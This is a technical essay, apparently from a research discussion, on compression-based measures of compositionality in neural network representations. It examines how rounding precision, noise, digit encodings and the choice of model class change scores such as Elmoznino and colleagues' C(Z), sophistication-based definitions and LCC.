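The philosopher Tim van Gelder's 1990 distinction between concatenative and functional composition clarifies the disagreement. In concatenative composition, the whole literally contains its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. Functional composition requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering the parts from the whole. For example, the pair (3, 1) can be stored as 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Neither 3 nor 1 appears in "24", but factorising the number recovers both.

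Applying one fixed rotation to every row changes the lamp's representation in a similar way. Every activation then depends on both position and brightness, but the reverse rotation recovers the original blocks. A rotation in 30 dimensions has 435 angles, which take about 3,500 bits at 8 bits each, however many rows the table has. A compression measure can therefore accommodate functional composition if the procedure for combining the parts is short.

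Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that tensor products only simulate compositionality, because they don't preserve the identity of the original elements. They have a point if preserving identity means that each element must be physically present in the whole. But if it is enough that the same vector can be recovered each time, a scheme with a reliable recovery procedure preserves identity.

Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, accepts that thoughts have sentence-like structure but rejects a claim that often goes with it, that thinking consists of operations on symbols with no relevant internal structure. He notes that current language models can represent a sentence as a sequence of word vectors, so the constituents are discrete even though the model computes with the numbers inside them. *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026) presents a brain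 model that combines the symbolic and numerical levels differently. It can be described as a symbolic computer that reads and writes memory states, but it is implemented as a set of coupled differential equations.

This conflicts with the compression definition only over the inputs to f. Procedures for combining and recovering vectors can work on a continuous range of vectors as well as on a finite list, but the definition allows only a finite list. The output of f raises no conflict, because f can turn a sentence into any vector, including one in which the parts overlap.

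### Continuous parts that recombine

Maps allow recombination without a fixed vocabulary. Any marker, such as a tree, can go anywhere on the map, but there is no finite list of places. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that moving a marker also changes its spatial content, so maps lack full role-filler independence. That distinguishes maps from sentences, but it doesn't make the possible places discrete.

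Machine learning offers a more precise example in additive decoders, functions that add up separate contributions from hidden variables. Elmoznino and colleagues cite work by Lachapelle and colleagues that relies on this assumption. For a lamp with position p and brightness b, an additive decoder has the form

x(p, b) = g(p) + h(b).

The lamp's original representation is a special case, in which g fills the first 15 places and h the last 15. Any additive decoder satisfies

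x(p, b) = x(p, b′) + x(p′, b) − x(p′, b′),

so three known rows are enough to work out a fourth, for any real values of position and brightness.

Continuous parts might still seem arbitrary, because the sum u = p + b and the difference v = p − b carry the same information as p and b. Additivity usually rules out this alternative. For x to be additive in u and v as well, its cross-derivative

∂²x/∂u∂v = (g″(p) − h″(b))/4

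must be zero everywhere, which means that g″ and h″ must both equal the same constant. This is true if the activations change in straight lines, and then the two descriptions work equally well. With almost any other curves, only the original description is additive. Lachapelle and colleagues proved a more general result: under certain conditions, including sufficiently curved responses, an additive decoder that reproduces the data recovers the original variables, up to their order and a change of scale that need not be linear.

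Elmoznino and colleagues object that definitions of this kind depend on strong assumptions about the representation or the network that uses it. Additivity is restrictive because it fails, for example, when one object in a picture hides another. This counts against defining compositionality as additivity, but not against letting f take continuous inputs. Additive decoders provide identifiable, reusable parts, which is all that the arguments from grouped abilities and reuse require. They don't protect against accumulating noise or provide a clear-cut test of whether two items are the same. The need for that protection and that test does support discreteness, but a system can have compositional representations without either one.

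## How the rounding step changes the score

Changing the spacing δ of the rounding grid can move the compositionality score of the same table from nearly 10 to nearly 1.

### The cost of a rounded number

Under a model with probability density p, a value x takes about −log2 p(x) − log2 δ bits once it is on the grid. The average over values drawn from p is

−∫ p(x) log2 p(x) dx + log2(1/δ) = h + log2(1/δ).

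The integral, including its minus sign, is the differential entropy h. It depends on the shape of the distribution, while log2(1/δ) is the same for every distribution. The rule is accurate when the density hardly changes within one grid cell.

A value spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a density of 1 everywhere, so h is 0 and the value takes 8 bits at δ = 1/256. If the value is spread evenly over only half that range, the density is 2, h is −1 and the value takes 7 bits. A negative h is not a problem because the number of bits also includes a second term, −log2 δ. The value of h also changes with the unit of measurement. Stating the lamp's position in centimetres instead of metres raises h by log2 100, or 6.64 bits, but it also makes δ 100 times larger for the same grid spacing, which lowers the second term by the same amount.

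For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ,

−log2 p(x) = ½ log2(2πσ²) + [(x − m)²/(2σ²)] log2 e.

The average of (x − m)² is σ², so the last term averages ½ log2 e. The differential entropy is therefore ½ log2(2πeσ²), or 2.05 + log2 σ, and the cost of a rounded value is

2.05 + log2(σ/δ) bits.

The number of bits needed to encode a value depends only on the ratio of the standard deviation σ to the rounding step δ. Encoding takes 8.69 bits when σ is 100 steps and 2.05 bits when σ is one step. The formula is inaccurate when σ is much smaller than δ. When σ is a tenth of a step, it gives −1.27 bits, which is impossible. Nearly all values then round to the same grid point, so the true number of bits is slightly above zero.

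### A bell curve on whole numbers

To avoid this problem, Elmoznino and colleagues draw their synthetic numbers from the Skellam distribution, which puts its probability directly on grid points. It describes the difference between two independent counts, such as the numbers of calls that two equally busy switchboards receive in an hour. If each count follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of unrelated events) with mean μ, their difference is a whole number with mean 0 and variance 2μ. Its probability of being k is

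P(k) = e^(−2μ) I_k(2μ),

where I_k is a modified Bessel function, which most numerical software can evaluate. To imitate a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, one sets 2μ = (σ/δ)² and multiplies the resulting whole number by δ.

In the standard synthetic example, the codebook entries have a standard deviation of 100 steps, so the Skellam distribution is almost indistinguishable from a normal one. The difference is visible in the noise, which has a standard deviation of only one step. About 46.6% of the noise values are 0, 20.8% each are +1 and −1, 5% each are +2 and −2, and fewer than 2% are larger in magnitude. This distribution is more sharply peaked than the normal curve, and a noise value takes 2.02 bits on average instead of 2.05.

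### The same table at four rounding steps

In the standard example, the language and its sentences take 53,158 bits at any rounding step. The 40 codebook entries and the 64,000 noise values (standard deviation 0.01) take more bits as the step shrinks. The table gives the expected bits and scores, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Rounding step δ | Language and sentences (bits) | Codebook (bits) | Noise (bits) | Score | Score without noise |
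|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53,158 | 215 | 5,790 | 9.9 | 249 |
| 0.01 | 53,158 | 348 | 129,515 | 1.41 | 154 |
| 0.001 | 53,158 | 481 | 343,617 | 1.15 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 53,158 | 613 | 556,221 | 1.10 | 88 |

These figures assume that λ, which the paper calls the quantization precision, is the grid spacing. They are based on the paper's text, not its published code. The text never defines λ exactly, but it supports this reading because the sampling procedure takes λ alongside the standard deviation. The reported results for vocabulary size cast some doubt on it, because their shape fits a remainder of about 1,000 bits. The noise would produce so few bits only if its standard deviation were about 0.036 grid steps, not one. If λ means something else, the scores belong to different values of δ, but they change with δ in the same way.

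Coarser steps raise the score further, up to a point. At δ = 1 the formulas give a score of 294, because the noise takes only about 100 bits and the codebook 81. At this step size, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least two of the ten words have identical entries, in which case no program needs to distinguish them. At δ = 10, nearly everything rounds to zero and the score falls to 1.

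The suggestion to use floating-point precision leaves the choice of format open. Standard 32-bit numbers between 1 and 2 are 2⁻²³ apart, and at that spacing the example scores 1.05. The common 16-bit format has a spacing of 2⁻¹⁰ over the same range and gives 1.15. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular for training neural networks, has a spacing of 2⁻⁷ and gives about 1.35. Floating-point numbers are also closer together near zero, so the penalty for an error of a given size depends on where it occurs.

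The score of 9.9 also depends on the generator adding Skellam noise after rounding, when the codebook entries already lie on the grid. At δ = 0.1, about 99% of the activations don't move, and nearly all the rest move by one full step, which is ten times the standard deviation of the noise. In a real network, the noise comes before the rounding. An activation in the middle of a cell would have to move five standard deviations to leave it, whereas one near a boundary often crosses it. Averaged over all positions within a cell, normally distributed noise then takes 0.26 bits per activation to encode instead of 0.09. The total is about 16,700 bits, which lowers the score to around 4, depending on how many of the 40 entries lie near a boundary.

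### Why the score tends to 1

Let S stand for the bits in the language and its sentences. Once δ is smaller than the noise, the score has the form

C(Z) = 1 + S / [a + b log2(1/δ)],

where a doesn't depend on δ and b is the number of continuous values the program has to write out. Here b is 64,040: the 64,000 noise values and the 40 codebook entries. Each halving of δ therefore adds 64,040 bits to the denominator and none to S. The denominator grows without limit, so the score tends to 1.

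The same argument works for any table with noise in every dimension. Suppose that, given a row's sentence, the noise in its D activations has a joint density with differential entropy h. The remainder for N rows is then about N[h + D log2(1/δ)]. If the bits for the language and its sentences stay below a fixed number S, then C(Z) − 1 is at most S divided by this remainder, and it tends to 0 as δ shrinks. This condition is needed because the shortest program may use different sentences for each δ, and the proof would fail if those sentences included the digits of the noise as extra words.

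The score approaches 1 slowly as the rounding step δ shrinks. With δ set to the spacing of 64-bit floating-point numbers between 1 and 2, the example still scores 1.02, and lowering it to 1.01 would take a step of about 4 × 10⁻²⁷. In practice, smaller steps make scores hard to tell apart. At δ = 0.01, the example scores 1.41 and a version with 64-word sentences scores 2.64, but at δ = 0.0001 they score 1.10 and 1.38.

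The sentences remain about as useful as δ shrinks. At δ = 0.01, a program that writes every activation separately, using one bell curve for all of them, takes about 556,000 bits, and the program with sentences takes 373,000 fewer. At δ = 0.0001, the saving is 371,000 bits. The score falls from 1.41 to 1.10 almost entirely because of extra digits of noise, which the sentences cannot predict.

Without noise, only the 40 codebook entries need more digits as δ shrinks, so b is 40 and the score falls much more slowly, from 154 at δ = 0.01 to 112 at 0.001. It still tends to 1, because randomly chosen entries have no description shorter than their digits. If the entries were numbers such as 1/2 and 1/3, a short program could produce them at any precision, and the score would hardly fall.

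The noise-free score has a different weakness: it depends heavily on the number of rows. Doubling the rows from 1,000 to 2,000 doubles the sentences but leaves the codebook the same size, so the score at δ = 0.01 rises from 154 to 307. With noise, the remainder doubles too, and the score stays at 1.41.

The score depends only on the ratio of spread to step, so rescaling the activations has the same effect as changing the step. Multiplying every activation in the example by ten, with δ fixed at 0.01, lowers the score from 1.41 to 1.15, even though the next layer of a network could divide its input by ten and leave the network's output unchanged. Setting δ to a fixed fraction of each layer's standard deviation would remove the dependence on scale, but someone would still have to choose the fraction.

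### The precision of the semantics

The paper uses the same λ for the data and for the numbers inside the semantics f, although only the data grid determines what the program must reproduce. The precision of the codebook entries is part of how the program reproduces the data, and the shortest program uses the precision that minimizes the combined length of the codebook and the corrections.

Suppose the codebook has its own step, ε. Rounding an entry to this grid shifts the prediction by an error with an average square of ε²/12. If the noise has a standard deviation σ, the shift adds

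ε² log2 e / (24σ²)

bits to the average correction. An entry that the program uses n times adds n times this amount, while writing out the entry takes log2(1/ε) bits plus a constant. The total is smallest when

ε = σ √(12/n).

A rarely used entry can therefore be rough, and one that thousands of predictions share is worth stating more precisely. In the example, each word occurs about 1,600 times, which gives a best step of about 0.0009. At that precision, the codebook takes 489 bits and its rounding errors add 29 bits of corrections. Making the data grid finer doesn't change this result, since further digits would save less in corrections than they take to write. (At δ = 0.01, the synthetic table can manage with only 348 bits because its generator places the codebook entries exactly on the grid.)

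With a shared rounding step, the codebook takes 613 bits at δ = 0.0001, about 95 more than the 518 needed with a separate step. The excess is negligible next to the 556,221 bits of noise, but it grows with the size of the semantics. A single rule in the paper's artificial grammars takes 1,738 bits at δ = 0.01 and 3,067 at δ = 0.0001, although the rule itself is no more complicated.

Separate precisions stop K(f) from growing with the data grid, but the remainder still grows, so a noisy table's score still tends to 1. They don't help a noise-free table either. The best ε shrinks with σ, and when there is no noise, the codebook has to match the data to the last digit, because any error in an entry has to be corrected in every row that uses it.

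### Using the difference instead of the ratio

The digits of noise appear in both K(Z) and K(Z|W), so they cancel in the difference, K(Z) − K(Z|W). Only the bits for the language and its sentences remain, so the difference is 53,158 in every row of the table above, with or without noise. It measures how much information the sentences carry about the representation. Shannon's mutual information behaves similarly. The entropies of two continuous variables both grow without limit as the grid becomes finer, but the information they share usually converges to a finite value.

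The difference is stable, but it ignores the semantics. If each scene in the table of 512 coloured shapes appears 100 times in random order, there are 51,200 rows, and their labels take 9 bits each, or 460,800 bits in total. At 8 bits per number, the semantics takes 1,920 bits if colour, shape and position have separate lists, and 122,880 bits if each scene has its own random set of 30 activations. The difference is 460,800 bits in both cases, whereas the ratio is 241 for the separate lists and 4.75 for the random sets. A vocabulary of 512 words, one for each scene, would give the same difference, so the difference can't be used to tell a sentence with parts from a single name.

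The difference also grows in proportion to the number of rows, N. Dividing by N corrects for this and gives about 53 bits per row in the standard example, but the result then measures only how much the sentences can express and no longer requires the semantics to be simple.

A later definition, from Elmoznino (2025), leaves out the noise in another way. It starts from sophistication, which Kolmogorov introduced to separate structure from randomness. Sophistication is the length in bits of the simplest model among all the two-part codes that achieve the shortest total length. A string of identical digits and a string of coin tosses both have low sophistication, because a few lines of code can describe the repetition or the coin. The definition then compares the best model of a whole with the best models of its parts, as the 2026 definition without a vocabulary does.

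In the standard example, this approach would leave out all the noise bits. If the codebook has its own precision, the model levels off at about 500 bits as δ shrinks. But the approach would also leave out the 53,151 bits that pick out the individual sentences, since the sentences are random draws from a simple language. The result would depend on the structure of the language and the codebook, and on how the table is divided into parts, but not on how much information the sentences contain. Estimating it would also require finding the boundary between model and noise, whereas C(Z) requires only the total bits with and without the sentences.

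### Information dimension and reversed rankings

A variable's information dimension is the number of bits it gains with each halving of δ, in the limit of small steps. Alfréd Rényi introduced the idea in 1959. Formally, it is the limit of H(δ)/log2(1/δ), where H(δ) is the entropy of the rounded variable. A variable with a finite list of values has dimension 0, because a finer grid eventually adds no bits. An ordinary continuous variable has dimension 1, and noise with a density over all 64 activations has dimension 64. An activation that is exactly zero half the time and continuous otherwise has dimension 1/2, because only half its values need more bits as δ shrinks.

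The dimension of a representation can be much smaller than its number of activations. Each row for the lamp on its rail has 30 activations, but the lamp's position and brightness determine all of them. If the curves are smooth and there is no noise, the rows have information dimension 2. A program that takes these two numbers as inputs needs only about two more bits per row each time δ halves.

With a fixed vocabulary, the assumed program predicts each activation from the sentence and corrects the 30 errors one at a time, as if they were independent. But one error in the position block is usually enough to work out where the lamp is within its stretch, and therefore the other 14 errors. Coding all 15 separately makes the remainder grow 15 times as fast as the information in the table. A low score at a fine step therefore partly reflects how the program codes the errors, and not only the lack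 of words for every position.

Information dimension also explains how changing the rounding step can reverse the order of two representations' scores. Suppose two tables both have four-word sentences from a vocabulary of 32 words, so each sentence takes 20 bits. The first table has noise with a standard deviation of 2.56 in one activation, and the second has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in four activations. All their other activations are noise-free and identify the words. Both tables have so many rows that the codebook hardly affects the score.

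With a rounding step of δ = 0.01, encoding the noise takes 10.05 bits per row in the first table and 8.09 in the second. Halving the step adds one bit to the first and about four to the second.

| Noise in each row | Score at δ = 0.01 | Score at δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| One activation, standard deviation 2.56 | 2.99 | 2.81 |
| Four activations, standard deviation 0.01 | 3.47 | 2.64 |

The second table scores higher at the coarser step because its noise is small, and the first scores higher at the finer step because its noise has fewer dimensions. When the sentences take equally many bits, the table whose noise has fewer dimensions always scores higher once the step is fine enough, however large its noise.

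Changing the rounding step can also reverse rankings when the dimension of the noise is the same. In the standard synthetic example, a vocabulary of 80 words scores 14.5 at δ = 0.1, compared with 8.4 for a vocabulary of 680. At δ = 0.01, the smaller vocabulary scores 1.76 and the larger one 1.98. With the coarse step, the noise takes so few bits that the larger codebook adds substantially to the denominator and lowers the score. With the finer step, the noise takes far more bits than either codebook, and the larger vocabulary scores higher because its sentences take more bits. The highest-scoring vocabulary has about 80 words at δ = 0.1, about 680 at δ = 0.01, and nearly 1,200 at δ = 0.001. These vocabularies describe tables from the same generator, with the same noise and the same rule for joining words, so any statement about which is the most compositional has to specify the rounding step.

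## Whether the digits of a number count as symbols

Any number on a grid is already a sequence of discrete symbols, namely its digits. At a rounding step of δ = 2⁻¹⁶, a number between 0 and 1 has 16 binary digits, which form a sentence of 16 words from a vocabulary of two. The semantics only has to add up the place values:

f(b₁, …, b₁₆) = b₁/2 + b₂/4 + … + b₁₆/2¹⁶.

Requiring discrete symbols therefore excludes very little, unless something else in the definition rules out sentences like these.

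### A smooth quantity with a high score

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 rows, each with a single activation equal to the position of the lamp on its one-metre rail, and every position is equally likely. The digits take 16,000 bits, and the published formula adds 5 bits for the language. The digits give the rounded value exactly, so there is no remainder. If the code that adds up the place values takes 100 bits, the compositionality score is 1 + 16,005/100, or about 161. With 10,000 rows it is about 1,601, because the digits take more bits as rows are added and the code stays the same length. Elmoznino and colleagues expected smooth, continuous representations to score low. Nobody seems to have published this objection to their definition, so it rests on the formulas alone.

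Adding activations doesn't prevent a high score. Suppose each row has 30 activations that rise smoothly from 0 to 1 as the lamp moves, each along its own curve, and that each curve has a 100-bit formula. The program can work out the position from its digits and then apply the 30 formulas. The activations cross their rounding boundaries at different positions, so 16 digits are no longer enough, but 25 digits give the correct rounded values in nearly every row. The score is then about 9 for 1,000 rows and 82 for 10,000, compared with 3.4 for the table of coloured shapes, which does have separable parts. The same method works for two quantities, even if every activation is an entangled function of both, as long as the functions have short formulas.

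The definition allows a number's digits to count as symbols. It permits any finite vocabulary, any maximum sentence length, and any function f from sentences to vectors. Elmoznino and colleagues present the freedom of f as an advantage over earlier measures, which assumed linear or hierarchical functions. The digit code also fits one of their examples of high compositionality, in which a given change to a sentence always adds the same vector to the representation. There, f only has to store one vector per change and add up those that apply. In the digit code, changing the third binary digit after the point from 0 to 1 always adds 1/8.

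Extra restrictions could block the digit code, but each has a drawback. An upper limit on vocabulary size wouldn't help, because the code needs only two words. A limit on sentence length would push some of the digits into the remainder, but a limit that allowed the 53-bit sentences in the paper's standard synthetic example would also allow three 16-bit numbers. Requiring each word to control its own separate activations would prevent 16 words from all acting on the same one. This would also exclude the paper's artificial grammars, where matrices mix the word vectors and every word can affect every activation.

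A defender of the definition could accept the high score because numerals are compositional, since anyone who understands 347 and 582 can understand 387. But the digits belong to the notation, and every rounded number has them, whatever the network does with it. If digits count as parts, a high score no longer distinguishes a representation of scenes from a thermometer reading.

### The tie between sentences and remainder

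The definition uses the shortest program, so the digits matter only if a program that uses them is at least as short as any other. For the 1,000 lamp positions, the program with digits is shorter, at 16,105 bits. A program without sentences has to encode each position as a correction under a normal distribution, which fits evenly spread values poorly. Each position therefore takes 16.25 bits instead of 16, for a total of about 16,255 bits.

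If the corrections could follow a flat distribution, each digit would take one bit wherever the program stored it. The following table gives calculated scores for sentences that hold only the first few digits and leave the rest to the remainder. It assumes 100 bits for the semantics in every case and omits the few bits for the language, so the total is always 16,100 bits.

| Digits in each sentence | Sentences (bits) | Remainder (bits) | Score |
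|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1.99 |
| 12 | 12,000 | 4,000 | 3.93 |
| 15 | 15,000 | 1,000 | 14.6 |
| 16 | 16,000 | 0 | 161 |

At least two programs can produce any string of n random bits. One treats all the bits as words, copies them out with a semantics of c bits, and scores 1 + n/c. The other has no sentences, leaves all n bits to the remainder, and scores 1. Their lengths differ by a constant that doesn't grow with n. The choice of programming language, which has nothing to do with the data, can therefore decide which program is shorter and which score the minimisation picks.

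Bits can also move the other way. Given p_w and f, a program can work out the overall probability of a row z by adding up the contributions of all possible sentences:

p(z) = Σ p_w(w) p(z; f(w)).

This sum is at least as large as the contribution of any single sentence, so encoding the row directly under p(z) never takes more bits than writing a sentence and then correcting it. The program therefore no longer needs sentences. In the table of coloured shapes, the 4,608 bits that identify the scenes would move into the remainder, and the score would fall from 3.4 to 1. The definition avoids this only because its corrections follow a normal distribution, which Elmoznino and colleagues chose for simplicity. If the corrections were less restricted, every representation could score 1. The sentences are already free enough that noise can score in the hundreds.

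The low-order digits of ordinary activations raise the same problem, because they are usually close to random. Suppose the sentences take S bits, the semantics F bits and the unpredictable digits R bits. The score can range from 1 + S/(F + R) to about 1 + (S + R)/F, depending on where the program puts those digits. In the standard synthetic example, 64 extra words per sentence could encode the noise, with the same probabilities that the corrections had. If this takes 100 extra bits of code, the score rises from 1.41 to about 409.

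Estimating the score with a discrete autoencoder wouldn't settle whether digits count as symbols. The training objective adds the bits for sentences to the bits for corrections without distinguishing them. The network's designer also has to fix the vocabulary size and sentence length in advance, which limits how many digits the sentences can hold.

### Taking the simplest model

Similar ties arise in every two-part code, and sophistication breaks them by taking the simplest of the tied models. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) calls such a model a minimal sufficient statistic. *Algorithmic Statistics* gives an example from ordinary statistics. For normally distributed data, the sample mean contains all the information the sample has about the true mean. The pair of means for the values in even positions and the values in odd positions also contains this information, but it includes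 irrelevant detail.

In their 2026 paper, Elmoznino and colleagues write the total length for a model m as

L_m(x) = K(m) + l_m(x),

where l_m(x) is the number of bits needed to specify x once the model is known. They call the simplest model with the smallest total the Occam's razor model, m_x. For the lamp positions, one model says that every digit is a fair coin toss and leaves 16,000 bits of data. Another contains all the digits and leaves no data. The first is far simpler, so the digits don't count as structure. It no longer matters whether they are words or corrections, because both are data.

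An exact rule of this kind is still fragile. Suppose the coin-toss description takes 16,040 bits, 40 of them for the model, and a program that contains the digits verbatim takes 16,030. The rule then selects the verbatim program, and every digit counts as structure. Definitions of sophistication therefore usually allow some slack in total length, but the result can depend on how much. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) notes that Koppel's version may be unstable for this reason, and describes a variant by Antunes and Fortnow, coarse sophistication, which adds the slack to the score as a penalty. The coin-toss model then scores 40 + 10 = 50, far lower than the verbatim one.

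It is also unclear how much of a compositional structure belongs in the model. In the standard synthetic example, the model could include the codebook, as seems natural, or it could specify only that there is some codebook with normally distributed entries, which are then encoded with the data. The second option takes at most a constant number of bits more in total, by the same argument as for the sum over sentences. The general model is simpler, so it determines the sophistication. The 348 bits of the codebook therefore count as structure only if the class of allowed models is narrow enough that every model must include a specific codebook.

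Vitányi, in *Meaningful Information*, proved that some strings have maximal sophistication, with no residual randomness. However, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that nobody can identify a specific string with high sophistication. The paper attributes this to Chaitin's theorem that every formal system has a limit L and cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above L. It adds that many complex objects lose their complexity under this measure because there is no limit on how long programs can run.

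### Comparing the models of a whole and its parts

Elmoznino's August 2025 definition uses these simplest models and needs no symbolic sentences. For an object x made of parts x_a and x_b, the amount of new compositional structure is

K(m_x | m_xa, m_xb),

the number of bits needed to describe the best model of the whole, given the best models of the parts. Elmoznino proposed it without experiments. Elmoznino and Lajoie's *Defining and quantifying compositional structure*, a blog-post version, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, and the experiments followed in the October 2026 paper.

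Suppose two strings of 1,000 random bits have one 200-bit block in common. Separately, each string looks like coin tosses, and storing the block in a model would save nothing. A description of both strings together has to include the block only once. It takes 200 bits for the block, about 19 for its two locations and 1,600 for everything else, which is about 180 bits fewer than writing out both strings. The model of the whole contains a block that neither part's model had, so the new structure amounts to about 200 bits.

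If each string already repeated the same block several times, both parts' models would contain that block, and joining them would add almost nothing. The score would also be near zero if each string repeated a different block, because the joint model would hold both blocks. Elmoznino and colleagues contrast this score with algorithmic mutual information, K(x_a) + K(x_b) − K(x_a, x_b), which counts all shared information and is still about 200 bits when both strings repeat the same block.

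The example works if a model is a list of reusable pieces. A more general model could specify only that 200 bits at one place recur at another, leaving the bits themselves to be encoded in the data. The new structure would then be a few dozen bits at most, so the choice of model class affects the score much as the choice of vocabulary and semantics did.

Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that their practical scores depend on the coding strategy. In one experiment, the models are grammars, or lists of replacement rules. For example, if A stands for 01 and B for AA, then B expands to 0101. The program adds a rule only if the rule saves more bits than it takes to state. The researchers evolved strings of 128 symbols from an alphabet of eight. To reward hierarchy, they repeatedly cut each string in half, down to pieces of four symbols, and favored strings whose grammars gained new rules at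 all five scales as the pieces were joined. The resulting grammars were shorter than those of strings evolved only for structure, measured by a large K(m_x), but had more levels of nesting.

The definition is not a direct replacement for C(Z), because a representation with cleanly separable parts would score about the same as one with no parts, at least when the split matches those parts. Splitting the lamp's representation into the 15 activations for position and the 15 for brightness gives two unrelated halves. The best model of the whole is then just the two separate models, so the score is near zero. A table of pure noise also scores near zero.

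How to divide an object is an open problem. Elmoznino and colleagues conjecture that the natural hierarchy is the one whose joins add the most new structure in total. For a table of activations, that hierarchy might not separate the quantities the network represents.

### Structured and unstructured bits

*Local Compositional Complexity* (Mahon, 2025) also divides the shortest description into two parts, but it restricts the models to a set that a computer can search. The structured part contains a model and an index of where the model applies. The unstructured part contains everything else needed to recover the exact data. The score, called LCC, is the length of the structured part.

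For images, the method sorts small patches into clusters. The model lists the centre and spread of each cluster, and the index gives the cluster of each patch. The unstructured portion records how each patch differs from its cluster's centre. If writing out a patch directly at 32-bit precision takes fewer bits, the method does that instead, and the patch counts as unstructured. The method repeats this process on larger patches, using the previous level's cluster labels, for up to four levels. At each level, it tries up to 15 clusters and keeps the number that gives the shortest description. Audio works the same way after conversion to a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time.

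| Data | Structured bits (LCC) | Unstructured bits |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images (ImageNet) | 499,367 | 10,161,028 |
| Black and white stripes | 247,405 | 8,175,601 |
| Half black, half white | 186,403 | 7,964,144 |
| Random images | 384 | 14,427,771 |
| English speech | 9,505 | 170,095 |
| Tuning fork | 4,808 | 178,929 |
| Rain | 295 | 200,477 |
| White noise | 273 | 191,116 |

The image figures are averages over 100 images, and the speech figure is for one of two English speakers. Natural images and speech scored highest, and noise scored close to zero even though its full description was longer. Text gave a similar result, with the first 7,500 characters of English Wikipedia articles scoring 14,637 on average and random strings scoring 0.

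Mahon also tested the Arecibo message, a picture of 1,679 black or white pixels that astronomers broadcast into space in the 1970s. A recipient would have to guess its width. The score was highest at the intended width of 23 pixels and next highest at 22, where the shapes are slanted but still recognisable.

The index makes up almost 99% of the score for natural images. Under sophistication it would mostly count as data, since it records which clusters occur where. LCC can include the index in the score without rewarding random digits because the model has to list every cluster. Splitting an evenly spread value into two clusters adds one bit to each label and saves one bit in the correction, so the split only lengthens the model. Spelling out all 16 digits would take 65,536 clusters, each listed separately, because the model has no rule for adding up place values.

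This protection comes from the choice of models, and Mahon argues that some such choice is essential. In one example, five prime numbers and seven other integers generate a long string that looks random to a person. A method that allowed every short program would count that string as highly regular. The restrictions also have odd effects. A half-black, half-white image, which one sentence can describe, scores more than a third as high as a photograph. The score also grows with the amount of data, so it measures how much structured content there is rather than how simply the parts combine.

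### Components of a network as parts

The parts can also be components of the network instead of features of its activations. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies description length to explanations of how a network works. It represents the network as a wiring diagram whose boxes are components, such as neurons, layers or attention heads. Each box stands for a function that can take and return continuous values, so there is no need for a vocabulary.

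Gauderis and colleagues define compositional description length as the sum of two terms. The representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the function in each box. The interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to connect those functions to concepts that a person understands. They prove that the sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation, because the two descriptions together already provide one way to produce the explanation, and the shortest way can't be longer.

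Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a 100 by 100 matrix, which takes 80,000 bits at 8 bits per number. The product of a 100 by 5 matrix and a 5 by 100 matrix might give nearly the same result, and storing these two matrices takes only 8,000 bits, plus a little for the extra wiring. Under the paper's parsimony criterion, this replacement shortens the description only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the interpretation complexity. It saves roughly 72,000 bits, but it might still fail the test if nobody can make sense of the two smaller matrices.

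The digit problem has less force for Gauderis and colleagues, who allow each explained component to differ from the original by up to a chosen tolerance, so an explanation can leave out digits too small to matter. They also minimise a sum instead of a ratio, so moving bits between the wiring and the boxes doesn't change the result. The difficulty is the interpretation complexity, which depends on who reads the explanation. Their guarantee that compressing the representation will shorten the whole description holds only if the code already gives shorter descriptions to networks that are easier to interpret.

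## Ways to charge for continuous parts

A score that allows continuous parts needs a rule for how many bits a real number takes. Four tests help in judging such a rule:

- **Equal error.** Every code in a comparison should reproduce the table equally accurately, because a code that drops detail will naturally be shorter.
- **Units and rounding.** The score should not depend on units of measurement, or on a rounding step that someone picked for convenience.
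- **Codebooks.** If one scheme has to pay for its stored vectors, so should its rivals, by the same rule.
- **Noise.** Random digits should not raise the score, as they did when 64 extra words per sentence lifted the standard synthetic example from 1.41 to about 409.

C(Z) compares codes at equal error because they all reproduce the rounded table exactly. It also includes the codebook in every total. But it depends on δ, and noise can improve the score.

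### A fixed permitted error

Rate-distortion theory grew out of Shannon's idea of describing data only to within a tolerance. For a normally distributed number with standard deviation σ and a permitted root-mean-square error τ, the minimum is

log2(σ/τ) bits

on average when τ is smaller than σ. Otherwise it is zero, because the mean is already a good enough guess. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the number takes 3.32 bits. Plain rounding takes slightly more. A grid with step δ has a root-mean-square error of δ/√12, so an error of 0.1 allows a step of 0.346, which takes 3.58 bits. Rounding large groups of numbers jointly can save most of the extra quarter of a bit.

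The description stops at the permitted error instead of at δ. Suppose each row of the standard synthetic example must be reproduced with a root-mean-square error of at most τ, and the noise is continuous with a standard deviation of 0.01. The language and its sentences still take 53,158 bits. The other figures are approximate calculations.

| Permitted error τ | Codebook (bits) | Remainder (bits) | Score |
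|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 162 | 0 | 329 |
| 0.02 | 268 | 0 | 199 |
| 0.005 | 518 | 64,000 | 1.82 |
| 0.001 | 518 | 212,600 | 1.25 |

Above the noise level, halving τ adds about one bit for each of the 40 codebook entries. Below it, halving τ adds one bit for each of the 64,000 noise values, and the score collapses.

The limit applies to each row. If only the average error over the whole table had to stay below 0.1, the program could save several hundred bits by getting about one word in 250 wrong.

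Comparing description lengths at unequal error can mislead. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, put the activations of one layer of the language model GPT-2 at 5,376 bits per token, and a sparse autoencoder's description of them at 1,405. They note that this comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder loses 7% of the variance. By rate-distortion theory, describing the layer's 768 activations with the same 7% error takes at most 768 × ½ log2(1/0.07), or about 1,470 bits, so nearly all of the apparent saving disappears when the errors are equal.

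Shannon's theory assumes a known probability distribution for the data. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, give a version for a single object x:

r_x(τ) = min { K(y) : d(x, y) ≤ τ }.

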